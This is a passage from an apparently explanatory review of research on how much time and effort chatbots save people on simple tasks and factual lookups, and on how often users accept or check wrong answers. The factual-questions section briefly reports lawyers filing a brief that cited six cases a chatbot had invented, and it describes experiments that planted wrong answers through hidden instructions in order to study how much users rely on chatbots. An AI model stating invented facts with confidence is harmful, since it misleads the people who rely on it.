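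The evidence is stronger for people who started with easy tasks. People who had used the chatbot for harder tasks later used it more than the control group did, but the difference between them and people who had done harder tasks alone was not statistically significant.

People who had done two tasks without help then used the chatbot about as often as the control group, so the difference comes from the people who started with AI. With reminders, by contrast, people also tended to repeat the last method when that method was memory. Perhaps most people would do the easy tasks in the chatbot study alone anyway, so doing two without help first changes nothing.

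Yu and colleagues conclude that having people do tasks by themselves isn't enough, and that an intervention may have to change people's beliefs about AI, though they didn't test one. In the reminder experiments, correcting people's beliefs about their own memory had mixed results.

Carryover may also have raised the rates in the first experiment, in which people did a random mix of easy and harder tasks. Someone who had just used the chatbot to add seven numbers might then have asked it for a synonym. That may partly explain why people used AI on 38% of easy tasks in that experiment but on only about 28% after working alone in this one. But the later experiment used a smaller set of tasks, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

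### Belief or inertia?

After the last task, participants rated how strongly they agreed that doing the tasks independently was faster than using AI. Both groups generally agreed, but people who had started with the chatbot agreed about a third of a point less on a seven-point scale. The groups' beliefs about effort did not differ significantly. On easy tasks like these, the chatbot makes people slightly slower on average. Yu and colleagues therefore warn of a feedback loop in which using AI makes people worse at judging how fast it is, which leads them to use it more.

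The experiment shows that using the chatbot leads people to use it more, but it does not show that a change in belief is the reason. Participants gave their ratings after making their choices, so some may have been justifying those choices. The ratings also shifted by only a third of a point, which is a small change to explain a difference of 17 percentage points in use.

Participants' explanations fit the researchers' account. Many said they had chosen whichever was faster, using the chatbot or doing the task in their head. One who worked without the chatbot wrote, "I am older than dirt, and can do math in my head", and added that this was faster than typing a prompt. But people can be wrong about their reasons. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people named urgency as the main reason for wanting AI's help with an email, yet urgency did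 not predict which emails they wanted help with. The paper suggests that the real reason may often have been to avoid mental effort, which sounds less professional.

Inertia is a simpler explanation. One participant explained, "I was already using the chatbot". The compulsory tasks may also have taught people how the chatbot worked, or led them to think the researchers approved of using it. Yu and colleagues accept that inertia could explain their result, but reply that it would have the same effect in real life. That seems right for a single sitting. A person who has a chat window open to draft an email may well type the next sum into it too. But participants made their free choices immediately after the compulsory tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

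The longer-term evidence comes from emotional support, a very different use of AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

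Most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again, so carryover towards humans was at least as strong here as carryover towards AI. Judging by the group sizes, about 68% of the people who talked to the chatbot had preferred AI beforehand, as had about 62% of those who talked to a person. The two questions weren't identical, so the comparison is rough.

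Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Their preferences about whom to talk to about personal matters shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This suggests that carryover can build up over weeks and depends on what people use the AI for. Because these preferences concerned personal matters, nobody yet knows whether a month of asking for sums and synonyms would lead people to ask for more of them.

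## Time and effort on simple tasks, with and without a chatbot

In Yu and colleagues' largest experiment, which compared how long people expected tasks to take with how long they took, using a chatbot saved little or no time on average. On easy tasks, people were about ten seconds slower with the chatbot, although people often say they give it such tasks because it is quicker. The chatbot did make the tasks feel easier, but by less than people expected.

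### Predictions and results

The experiment used the same 24 tasks, from adding 27 and 56 to writing a five-sentence review of a water bottle. In one part, the researchers randomly assigned 1,001 people to do four tasks each, either alone or with GPT-4o. The chatbot group had to send GPT-4o at least one message before they could move on. The other group couldn't use AI, and the page stopped them from copying and pasting. A hidden timer ran during each task. Afterwards, participants rated their effort from 1 to 7 on the shortened NASA-TLX.

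In the other part, 600 people read descriptions of the tasks and predicted how much time and effort each would take. Everyone made predictions for working alone. Some also made them for working with AI, and the rest for working with another participant, whom the researchers described as highly intelligent.

| Average per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
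| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| **Time saved** | **55.7 seconds** | **7.5 seconds** |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| **Effort saved** | **0.90** | **0.62** |

The actual time saving was small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot slowed people down on the easy versions, which took them an average of 70.2 seconds with it and 60.2 seconds alone. Because people were still slightly faster with the chatbot overall, it must have saved them roughly 25 seconds on the harder versions.

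### Two different mistakes

In the notation introduced earlier, with *E* for effort, the speedup illusion and the offloading illusion are:

*t̂*<sub>H</sub> − *t̂*<sub>A</sub> > *t*<sub>H</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub>, which here is 99.0 − 43.3 > 93.7 − 86.2

*Ê*<sub>H</sub> − *Ê*<sub>A</sub> > *E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>A</sub>, which here is 2.66 − 1.76 > 2.36 − 1.74

People predicted well how long tasks would take without AI, but they expected tasks to take half as long with AI as they actually did (*t̂*<sub>A</sub> < *t*<sub>A</sub>). The paper's text prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its data clearly show the direction given here. People also predicted correctly how easy the tasks would feel with AI, but they expected them to feel harder without it than they actually did (*Ê*<sub>H</sub> > *E*<sub>H</sub>).

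People saved about two-thirds as much effort as they expected, but only about a seventh as much time.

On easy tasks, people overestimated their time alone by about 9 seconds and underestimated their time with AI by about 39 seconds. These figures imply that they expected AI to save them about 38 seconds per task, but they took 10 seconds longer with it.

People expected help from another participant to save them less than help from a chatbot, only about 11 seconds and 0.12 points of effort. Nobody timed people working with a human helper, so it isn't clear whether this prediction was right. But the lower prediction rules out the idea that people assume any help will be quick.

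The less people enjoyed thinking, the more time they expected AI to save them. People with a more favourable view of AI did not expect it to save them more time, even though such people used the chatbot more in the free-choice experiment. So some people may use AI because they like or trust it, rather than because they are especially optimistic about its speed.

Yu and colleagues suggest that AI is still new enough that people can't vividly picture themselves using it, and so underestimate how long it takes. In the companion study, the team suggests that people confuse time with effort. Sending a question and waiting for the answer takes little effort, so people may assume it takes little time. This fits the finding that people accurately predicted the effort of using AI but not the time. A simpler possibility is that people think of how quickly a chatbot replies and forget about the other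 steps. Neither study tested these explanations against each other.

### Where the time goes

People using the chatbot spent an average of 48.7 seconds prompting it and 37.6 seconds dealing with the response. Prompting alone took longer than the 43.3 seconds people had predicted for the whole task.

Those two figures add up to the full 86 seconds, so Yu and colleagues must have counted the time the model took to reply as part of one or the other. This makes little difference, because the model took about three seconds to reply in the companion study.

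In the companion study, the team measured prompting time from the chatbot's opening message to the user's last prompt. If they did the same here, the 48.7 seconds includes reading the task and deciding what to ask, as well as typing. In longer conversations it would also include reading the earlier replies, although more than 81% of conversations had only one prompt and one reply. People working alone have to read the task too, so using AI doesn't really add that reading time.

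People who used AI were faster on average than those working alone when they pasted their prompts, but slower when they wrote their own. They pasted 41% of their prompts straight from the instructions. Tasks took an average of 66.2 seconds with pasted prompts, 102.0 seconds with prompts people wrote themselves, and 93.7 seconds without AI.

People chose how to prompt, so this comparison isn't a fair test of pasting. Those who pasted may have been in more of a hurry, and some of the others had already done much of the work themselves. One person wrote a one-sentence summary of a story and then asked the chatbot for its opinion. Another split the seven-number sum into three messages, starting with "what is 672+328", and seems to have added two of the smaller numbers in their head.

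The averages that Yu and colleagues publish don't establish their conclusion that on easy tasks even pasting the question into the chatbot was slower than working alone. Across all tasks, people who pasted were about 20 seconds faster than the average chatbot user. If that was also true on easy tasks, they would have taken about 50 seconds, less than the 60 seconds that people took alone. But the advantage of pasting was probably smaller on easy tasks, since a short question takes little time to type, so pasting could have been faster or slower than working alone.

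Outside an experiment, people often have no written question to paste. Someone adding two prices in a shop, or looking for a better word than "enjoy", has to write the question themselves, so the slower figure is probably the better guide for them.

### Which tasks were faster with AI

Only some of the differences on individual tasks were statistically significant. These are the ones for which Yu and colleagues give figures:

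| Task | Average effect of using AI |
|---|---|
| Review a water bottle in five sentences | 89 seconds faster |
| Rewrite a 62-word text more clearly | 81 seconds faster |
| Name five other words for "enjoy" | 57 seconds faster |
| Summarise a 200-word story in one sentence | 37 seconds faster |
| Add seven numbers | 31 seconds faster |
| Summarise a 50-word story in one sentence | 23 seconds faster |
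| Respond to a longer trolley problem | 22 seconds slower |
| Name one Olympic medallist | 31 seconds slower |
| Name the colour made by mixing white and black | 35 seconds slower |
| Name the colour made by mixing six colours | 41 seconds slower |

The paper counts a fifth task that was slower with AI but doesn't say which. The other 13 showed no clear difference.

Most of the tasks that were faster with a chatbot take a lot of reading, thinking or typing to do alone. Difficulty doesn't fully explain which tasks are worth handing over, since mixing six colours was one of the harder versions and had the largest loss. Naming a colour takes one word, so the chatbot saves almost no work, and people still have to ask the question and read the reply.

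The trolley problem is slightly different because participants had to give their own opinion. Some had already made up their minds and asked the chatbot only to put their reasons into words. One explained, "Nobody gets hurt so I want to do it."

The 81 seconds saved on the rewriting task may overstate the advantage of AI, because people working alone couldn't copy the text. They had to type out their new version in full, including any sentences they wanted to keep, while people in the chatbot group could ask for a new version and use that. At home, people working alone would have pasted the original and changed the parts they didn't like.

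The experiment found no clear difference in time for the sum 27 + 56, but there may still have been one. With about 84 people doing each task each way, the smallest difference that reached significance was about 22 seconds. If asking a chatbot for a sum wastes nine or ten seconds, as seems likely, the experiment would probably miss it. The researchers could detect a ten-second loss only by combining all the easy tasks.

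### Delegating everything, or only some things

The average result describes someone who gives every task to the chatbot, but a person who chose well would save more time. At the average speeds in the experiment, all 24 tasks would take about 37.5 minutes without the chatbot and about 34.5 minutes with it, a saving of three minutes. Using the chatbot only for the six tasks that it sped up would reduce the total to about 32 minutes, a saving of more than five.

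Cara still takes less time than she would working alone, because half of the 24 tasks are harder versions. With a different mix she might not. If she had one long text to rewrite and ten easy tasks on an ordinary day, using the chatbot would save her 81 seconds on the rewriting but add about 100 seconds to the rest, so she would take about 19 seconds longer overall. Dan would save 81 seconds on the same tasks by delegating only the rewriting.

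Dan's advantage is somewhat exaggerated because he chose his tasks after seeing the results. Some of the measured savings will be partly luck, and nobody knows in advance exactly which tasks will be faster with a chatbot. He could still get most of the advantage by following a rough rule of using the chatbot for answers that would take a while to write or think of, but not for a single word.

All these amounts are small. Even on the worst task, a person would have to make the mistake about 90 times to lose an hour.

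### Why people who chose AI reported more effort

People randomly assigned to use the chatbot rated the tasks about 0.6 points less effortful. But when people could choose, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone, by 0.12 points in the free-choice experiment described earlier and 0.11 points in the experiment on carryover.

Self-selection can produce this reversal, just as it made the chatbot look slower in the earlier example of Ann and Ben. Suppose Ann would rate a task 1.5 for effort without the chatbot, Ben would rate it 2.5, and using the chatbot would lower either rating by 0.6. If only Ben uses it, he reports 1.9, which is 0.4 more than Ann, even though the chatbot reduced his rating by 0.6.

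The ratings from the two kinds of experiment fit this explanation well:

| Average effort rating | Worked alone | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance decided | 2.36 | 1.74 |
| Participants decided | 1.99 | 2.11 |

People who chose to work alone found it easier than people who were told to work alone, and people who chose the chatbot reported more effort than people who had to use it. Both differences are about 0.37 points and in the direction that self-selection would produce. Self-selection can happen between tasks as well as between people, because participants used the chatbot more on the harder versions.

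In the free-choice experiment, people used AI on 47% of tasks, and the average effort rating across all tasks was about 2.05, or about 0.3 points lower than the 2.36 reported by people who had to work alone. If AI saves 0.62 points each time someone uses it, using it on 47% of tasks should lower the average by 0.29, which is very close to the observed difference. The two experiments involved different people, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that those who chose the chatbot did save effort.

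However, some of the extra effort may have been real. A person who tries to think of a medallist, gives up and then asks the chatbot has worked on the task twice. Someone who works out an answer and then checks it with the chatbot has too.

Self-selection affects time in the same way. People who chose AI took about six seconds longer in the free-choice experiment, which could have been chance, and seven seconds longer on the easy tasks in the carryover experiment, which was statistically significant. Yu and colleagues present the second result as further evidence that AI can slow people down, but the random assignment experiment is much better evidence of that.

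According to the paper's abstract, people choose AI even when it offers "no meaningful time or effort savings". This is right about time on easy tasks, but the claim about effort is based on comparisons in which people chose for themselves whether to use AI. The randomised experiment contradicts that claim, because AI significantly reduced effort on 17 of its 24 tasks. Only 12 of the 24 were harder versions, so at least five of the 17 were easy ones.

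Whether 0.6 points is a meaningful saving is partly a matter of judgement. The scale starts at 1, so a fall from 2.36 to 1.74 removes almost half of the effort that people reported above the minimum. Ratings of mental demand and hard work each fell by almost a full point, while ratings of feeling rushed, unsuccessful or insecure fell by less than half a point. But people didn't find the tasks very demanding to begin with.

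People were slightly worse at predicting their effort with AI than the average suggests, because their errors on individual questions cancelled out. They found the tasks slightly more mentally demanding than they had predicted, but they also felt more successful and less insecure.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) tested a very different tool, a chatbot for making decisions in industrial work, against an ordinary dashboard. Similarly, people reported a lower workload with the chatbot, but overall they took about as long as with the dashboard.

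### How far to trust the averages

The team's companion study also found no overall difference in time, although people were 26 seconds faster with AI on the harder tasks, close to the 25 seconds implied by the later experiment. People again reported less effort with AI, and the difference was significant on 15 of the 24 tasks. They also again expected AI to be much faster than it was. However, only three individual tasks showed a significant difference in time, so which tasks AI speeds up is less certain than the overall pattern.

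The companion study isn't an independent replication, because the same researchers used similar tasks and the same recruitment website. Some people may have taken part in both studies. But the tasks were not identical (one involved summarising a satirical article, for example), so the two sets of timings are separate data.

In the later experiment, 307 people both made predictions and did the tasks, which is more than half of those who made predictions. Anyone who had already done some of the tasks should have predicted better, and anyone who had already read them might have worked faster. This overlap could have changed the size of the speedup illusion, but it is hard to see how it could have created a gap of 48 seconds. It also doesn't undermine the comparison between working alone and working with AI, because people were randomly assigned to one or the other.

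A bigger limitation is that people in the chatbot group had to use the chatbot, even if they instantly knew that Wednesday comes two days after Monday. In everyday life, many of them would answer for themselves and lose no time.

The researchers also left out wrong and poor-quality answers, which made up 4.7% of answers from people working alone and 2.3% from people using AI. This makes the times easier to compare but hides one benefit of the chatbot. If it reduced bad answers by the same amount on easy tasks, people would spend about seven extra minutes using it for each bad answer it prevented, which would be worthwhile for a tax return but not for a pub quiz.

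Sixty seconds also seems a long time for an easy task. One reason is that some of the easy tasks involved writing, such as thanking a party guest or justifying a decision in three sentences. Another is that a few slow people can raise an average. With 84 people in a group, one person who leaves the page open for ten minutes adds about seven seconds to the group's average for that task. This could happen in either group, so it probably makes the results less precise rather than favouring one group. For both reasons, 60 seconds is not a good estimate of the typical time for a sum.

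### What a better model could change

A model faster than GPT-4o would save little time on easy tasks. If the model had replied instantly, the average easy task would have taken about 67 seconds instead of 70, still longer than the 60 seconds that people took alone.

Newer models might be slower, because many spend time reasoning before they answer. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such delays in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. They gave 240 people three short writing or advice tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving an email to a friend. GPT-4o's replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group.

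People sent about as many prompts whether the delay was short or long, an average of nearly two per task. At that rate, cutting the delay from 20 seconds to 2 would save about 34 seconds of waiting on each task. But it wouldn't necessarily make the work feel easier, because the delay had no significant effect on any of the six NASA-TLX workload scales.

People who waited only two seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful than people who waited longer, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, although the same model wrote all the replies. Some participants said they took a delay as a sign that the AI was thinking. A company that wants its chatbot to seem clever may therefore have a reason not to make it as fast as possible.

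About a fifth of the people who waited 20 seconds each time said they had noticed no delay. Overlooking waiting time could make AI seem faster than it is, but it can't explain much of the speedup illusion in Yu and colleagues' experiment, where the wait was probably only about three seconds and people were wrong by 43 seconds.

A better model could save people more time after it replies. People spent 37.6 seconds on the response, and some had to ask for changes. One person who wanted a single-sentence review of a water bottle had to follow up with "1 SENTENCE ONLY". A model that reliably gave a short answer in the right form would avoid some of this extra work. The savings could be larger on harder tasks, where there is more to read and correct.

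### Talking instead of typing

People spend most of their time on their own side of the conversation, so a quicker way to ask might help more than a quicker reply. *Say What?* (Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which speaking was up to three times faster than typing on a phone. In the invented figures for 27 + 56, that would cut the time for asking from six seconds to two. The whole exchange would then take five seconds without a check, only one second longer than doing the sum alone, and someone slower at adding would save time.

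But people don't necessarily want to talk to a computer. Riegel and colleagues let 919 programming students type or speak their prompts, and 88.5% only typed. Many said they preferred typing because it gave them more control and the software sometimes misheard them.

Their caution had some basis. On the first of the three main problems, 52% of typed prompts worked the first time, compared with 35% of spoken prompts that students sent without editing. The figures were 58% and 38% on the second problem, and the difference on the third was small enough to be chance. Students who corrected the transcript before sending it did about as well as those who typed, but correcting it takes time.

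The students chose how to enter their prompts, so those who spoke may have differed in other ways. They also didn't need many more attempts, and on the first problem both groups averaged about 1.7 messages before they succeeded. The study doesn't show whether speaking would be worthwhile for simple questions, because it didn't measure time and because describing a computer program aloud is much harder than saying "27 plus 56".

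For longer pieces of writing, much of the benefit of talking to an AI may come from speaking itself. *StepWrite* (2025) compared several spoken writing tools. With ChatGPT's voice mode, people took an average of 150 seconds on writing tasks and 168 seconds on replies, including revisions. With plain dictation, which only turns speech into text, they took 154 and 185 seconds, so the AI saved only 4 and 17 seconds.

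### Help without a chat window

Another way to avoid the time and effort of asking is to put help where people are already working. A spellchecker underlines "borwn" as soon as someone types it, so they don't have to write a question or read a reply. AI could do the same for more complicated mistakes.

Faster work may be less accurate, however. *Say it or AI it* (2025) tested hands-free text correction in virtual reality. When several words were wrong, people took 25.7 seconds with AI correction and 33.8 seconds with voice correction, but the final text had a word error rate of 0.41 with AI and 0.17 with voice. Fixing the remaining errors could easily take up the eight seconds saved.

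An assistant inside an app can also save clicks without saving time. In the website experiment by Dizon and colleagues, students told to rely on the assistant averaged 5.7 clicks per job, compared with 10.0 for those without it. But they took 46.6 seconds per job, compared with 48.2 for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who had the assistant but no instructions about using it took 51.9 seconds.

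Dizon and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of such an assistant may be less effort rather than more speed. Yu and colleagues found something similar, but Dizon and colleagues' evidence is weaker because they counted clicks, which leaves out the effort of typing a request, and didn't ask students how hard the jobs felt. The experiment also provides little evidence of how much time each request saved, because students used the assistant so rarely. If every message had saved ten seconds, the average job would have been only three or four seconds shorter, which a study of 73 people could easily miss.

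*Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) gives the clearest sign that the tool's design matters. It tested two tools that help people use complicated data-analysis websites, one that gave guidance by changing the page itself and one that was an ordinary chat assistant. People finished in an average of 181.7 seconds with the built-in guidance and 241.5 seconds with the chat assistant. The study didn't include people working without help, so it doesn't show whether either tool is faster than working alone.

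Some tools offer help before anyone asks. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day study of software developers, people spent an average of 45.4 seconds considering suggestions in chats that the AI had started, compared with 101.4 seconds in chats they had started themselves. They may have been asking harder questions in their own chats, so the difference may not be due entirely to the design. Unrequested help can also waste time. The developers generally rejected suggestions that came after they had declined an edit, but they still had to look at them first.

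## Speed, errors and checking when people ask factual questions

Someone who asks a chatbot to find a spelling mistake can see at once that "borwn" is wrong, but someone who asks which of two cars has more room for luggage usually can't tell whether the answer is right, because they didn't know it to begin with. Ibrahim and colleagues add that chatbots state invented facts in the same fluent, confident language as true ones. The user can trust the answer, which is quick, or check it, which may take as long as finding it another way. That usually means a web search, since few people could work out the answer unaided.

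### Chatbots against web search

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 people to choose vehicles for a delivery business. Participants had to pick the SUV with more cargo space relative to its length in each of five pairs. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a conventional search engine or an AI tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model in wide use by early 2023.

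The first four pairs were popular cars that the model usually described correctly. In the fifth pair, it tended to give the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the back seats up instead of down.

| Average result | Web search | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the fifth pair | 93% | 47% |

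The AI tool halved the time, with no loss of accuracy on the first four pairs (the three-point difference could easily be chance). This saving is far larger than the one Yu and colleagues found on simple tasks, probably because the alternative to AI was slower here. Search engine users had to find up to four measurements and do some arithmetic, while AI users could ask for the whole comparison in one question.

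On the fifth pair, the AI tool gave correct information to 24 of its 51 users, who all chose correctly, and wrong information to the other 27, who all chose wrongly. So the 47% reflects how often the tool was right. People in the two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

Whether people got a wrong answer depended partly on how they asked. Among people who asked only once, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the task, while those who got a right answer tended to have reworded it. Pasting saved time in Yu and colleagues' experiment, but here it seems to have made mistakes more likely. The Decoder's *Study compares ChatGPT's and Google's search performance and user experience* describes a small early experiment in which ChatGPT users scored 5.83 on a fact-checking task and Google users 8.37. There too, ChatGPT's accuracy depended on the wording, and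 users had no way of knowing which wording was better.

Chatbots did better in other comparisons. NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making* describes an experiment in which 1,503 people used ChatGPT or Google to choose a smartphone or a theme park. The chatbot users visited fewer other websites and chose just as well, according to *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). That paper also cites a comparison of Bing Chat with Bing Search on 24 tasks, in which people performed equally well with either but spent less time and effort with the chatbot.

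### Less effort, weaker reasons

Comparing websites is tiring, but it may also help people understand a subject. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) gave 91 students in Germany exactly 20 minutes to find out whether mineral nanoparticles in sunscreen might be a health risk. They randomly assigned each student to use either Google or ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The students rated their mental load immediately afterwards and then, without using notes, wrote a recommendation to a fictitious friend and gave reasons for it.

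The questionnaire measured three kinds of load, each on a scale from 1 to 7, with lower scores meaning less load. ChatGPT users found the material less complex (3.16 against 4.43) and the important points easier to pick out (3.00 against 3.96). The largest difference was in how much effort they needed to make sense of the information (3.14 against 4.79). But the reasons they gave were weaker, averaging 1.20 points against 1.87 out of a possible seven.

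Because everyone had the same 20 minutes, the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT was faster. It does suggest that students didn't use the effort they saved to explore the topic in more depth. They wrote from memory, so some may have read good arguments and forgotten them. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports a similar loss in what people learn. These findings matter little for a question such as the capital of France, which needs no argument.

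ChatGPT was so new in 2023 that Stadler had to give the students instructions for using it. He told Refractor, in *Are Chatbots Eroding Our Thinking Abilities?*, that chatbots are obsolete by the time careful research on them is published. A current model would probably give students better arguments to repeat, but Stadler worries that more detailed answers will lead people to leave even more of the thinking to chatbots.

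### Following planted mistakes

To measure how often people accept a chatbot's mistakes, researchers need to know when it is wrong. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make the GPT-4o chatbot randomly give either the right answer to each puzzle or the tempting wrong one, such as 10 cents for the ball. Both kinds of answer came with a short explanation. People could in principle have caught the mistakes by reasoning, which they often can't do with an unfamiliar fact.

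In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Without a chatbot, people solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With one available, they solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer without evaluating it. The behaviour alone doesn't prove that people didn't evaluate the answer, because someone who had already reached the tempting wrong answer of 10 cents and asked the chatbot to confirm it would also count as surrendering. Many people would have given the tempting answer without the chatbot. People consulted it on about 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If those who asked were otherwise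 typical, the overall 14-point fall in accuracy implies a fall of about 27 points among them, so roughly 27 of every 80 people who followed a wrong answer would have been right without it.

Access to the chatbot raised average accuracy to about 51%, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. On these figures, access would help as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. This threshold is low because people are bad at the puzzles. In the car experiment, web searchers were right more than 90% of the time and AI users caught no mistakes, so the AI tool would have to be about as accurate as a web search to avoid making people's choices worse.

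In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% of those they did without it.

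The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which one helped. The feedback may also work differently in ordinary life, because people soon learn to be careful when they see a chatbot fail on every other puzzle, but learn to stop checking when it is right 99 times in a row.

### Who checks, and when

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognised themselves in a mirror. (The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but many websites name elephants.) The page already showed a chatbot's answer with links to sources, and this answer was wrong for about half of the questions. To check it, people could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button for a Google search or go anywhere else online, while a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

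To check the answers, 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none and only 54 for some. But when the researchers asked how they had decided whom to believe, 115 described checking only under certain conditions. Some of them may have used another chatbot for the remaining questions, but others were probably less selective than they thought.

People were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong. They were more likely to visit one if they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot, and much less likely if they trusted chatbots in general. Thinking a question was too hard for the chatbot helped people reject wrong answers, but it also led them to reject right ones, and overall it slightly lowered their accuracy.

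Visiting more websites did not make people more accurate either. The researchers chose questions on which websites disagree, so this result may not hold for facts that are easy to confirm. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as an alternative way to check. However, individuals were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual, so people who seek a second AI opinion may just be better at this kind of question.

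Half of the participants saw a friendlier chatbot that used emojis and began with "Amazing question!", and they were slightly more likely to agree with its wrong answers.

Asking the same chatbot again is a poor substitute for checking elsewhere. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they did tasks such as summarising an article and planning a trip with a GPT-4 chatbot that gave them planted misinformation. People who avoided the mistakes tended to read the task carefully first and edit whatever they pasted. Those who accepted the mistakes copied whole sections, and some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question before accepting the misinformation. The researchers had set the time limits so that people would need the chatbot's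 help to finish, which is unlikely to have encouraged checking.

Warning people when an answer is uncertain can help them avoid errors. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted in red any measurement to which the model had assigned a probability of 50% or less. On a comparison that the model tended to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also marked confident figures in green. Among people who saw the colours and whose first question compared the two cars directly, 15 of 31 followed up when the answer was likely to be wrong, compared with 5 of 24 when it was right.

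But the researchers had set up the tool so that its mistakes usually came with low confidence and a second question returned the correct figures. Real chatbots can be confidently wrong, and may repeat the mistake. The experiment shows that people can use a good warning, though more than four in ten still chose the wrong car when they had one. It didn't test whether real chatbots give such warnings.

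### When checking cancels the saving

Suppose that finding a fact takes three minutes with a web search and one minute with a chatbot, so the chatbot saves two minutes. Checking its answer on a website takes another 1.5 minutes and catches every mistake, and finding the right answer after catching one takes a further minute. Suppose also that the web search is never wrong. All these figures are assumptions. Checking is then worthwhile if:

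*error rate × cost of a mistake > checking time + error rate × repair time*

| Chatbot's error rate (assumed) | Time saved if the user checks every answer | Checking pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 18 seconds | 8.5 minutes |
| 1 in 20 | 27 seconds | 31 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 29 seconds | 2.5 hours |

If 1 in 20 answers is wrong, checking every answer cancels the time saved once each check takes about 1 minute 57 seconds. In the car experiment, the AI tool saved 1.8 minutes, but the full web search took 3.4 minutes, so someone who checked the tool's answer by doing that search would have saved time by starting with it.

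Greater accuracy barely helps people who check every answer, because checking takes up most of the time they could have saved, but it helps people who check nothing much more. If 1 in 20 answers is wrong, using a chatbot without checking is faster overall than the web search unless each mistake loses the user more than 40 minutes. If 1 in 100 is wrong, that limit rises to more than three hours. Some mistakes do far more harm than that, and colleagues may spend hours correcting them. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a chatbot had invented.

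Quicker checking affects the time saved more than a better model does. If the chatbot links to a page that plainly states the fact, and reading it takes 20 seconds, then at an error rate of 1 in 20 a person can check every answer and still save about 97 seconds. But people rarely open these links. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited.

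### Better models and misplaced doubt

The wrong answers in these experiments don't show how often chatbots are wrong, because researchers planted them or picked questions that the model tended to fail. The models are also old. Yazan and colleagues, who used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had planned to use questions from a public collection that two search-enabled chatbots had both answered badly. They found that newer models could already answer most of them, so they had to write five of their six questions themselves. People using a current chatbot will almost certainly see far fewer mistakes than these participants did, though this doesn't give an error rate for ordinary factual questions.

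As chatbots make fewer mistakes, rejecting right answers accounts for a larger share of users' errors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers but also 7.3% of its right ones. Suppose they behaved the same way with a chatbot that was wrong once in 20 times. Out of 1,000 answers, they would reject about 10 wrong ones and 69 right ones. They would do better to accept every answer from such a chatbot, unless they could learn to doubt more selectively.

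People who worked alone or searched the web also made mistakes in these experiments. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online about a false or misleading news article made people 18–22% more likely to rate it as true.

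## What records of everyday use show

In the experiments, researchers chose the tasks and put a chatbot on the page. Chatbot companies' records show what people ask for in everyday life, when they come up with their own requests. Arithmetic makes up a small share of these requests, while editing and factual questions are much more common. But it is hard to tell from the records how many of the requests were trivial.

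### Sums, edits and factual questions

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted a representative sample of ChatGPT messages by topic. They were economists at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and one at Harvard. According to Rediff's *How The World Uses ChatGPT* (2025), the sample covered 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025, and 11% of use was editing or critiquing text the user supplied. The other two shares below come from eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The examples are invented.

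| Category | Share of messages | Trivial example | Harder example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | about 24% | What is the capital of France? | Which of these ten cars has the most luggage space? |
| Editing or critiquing supplied text | about 11% | Correct "borwn" | Reorganise a dissertation chapter |
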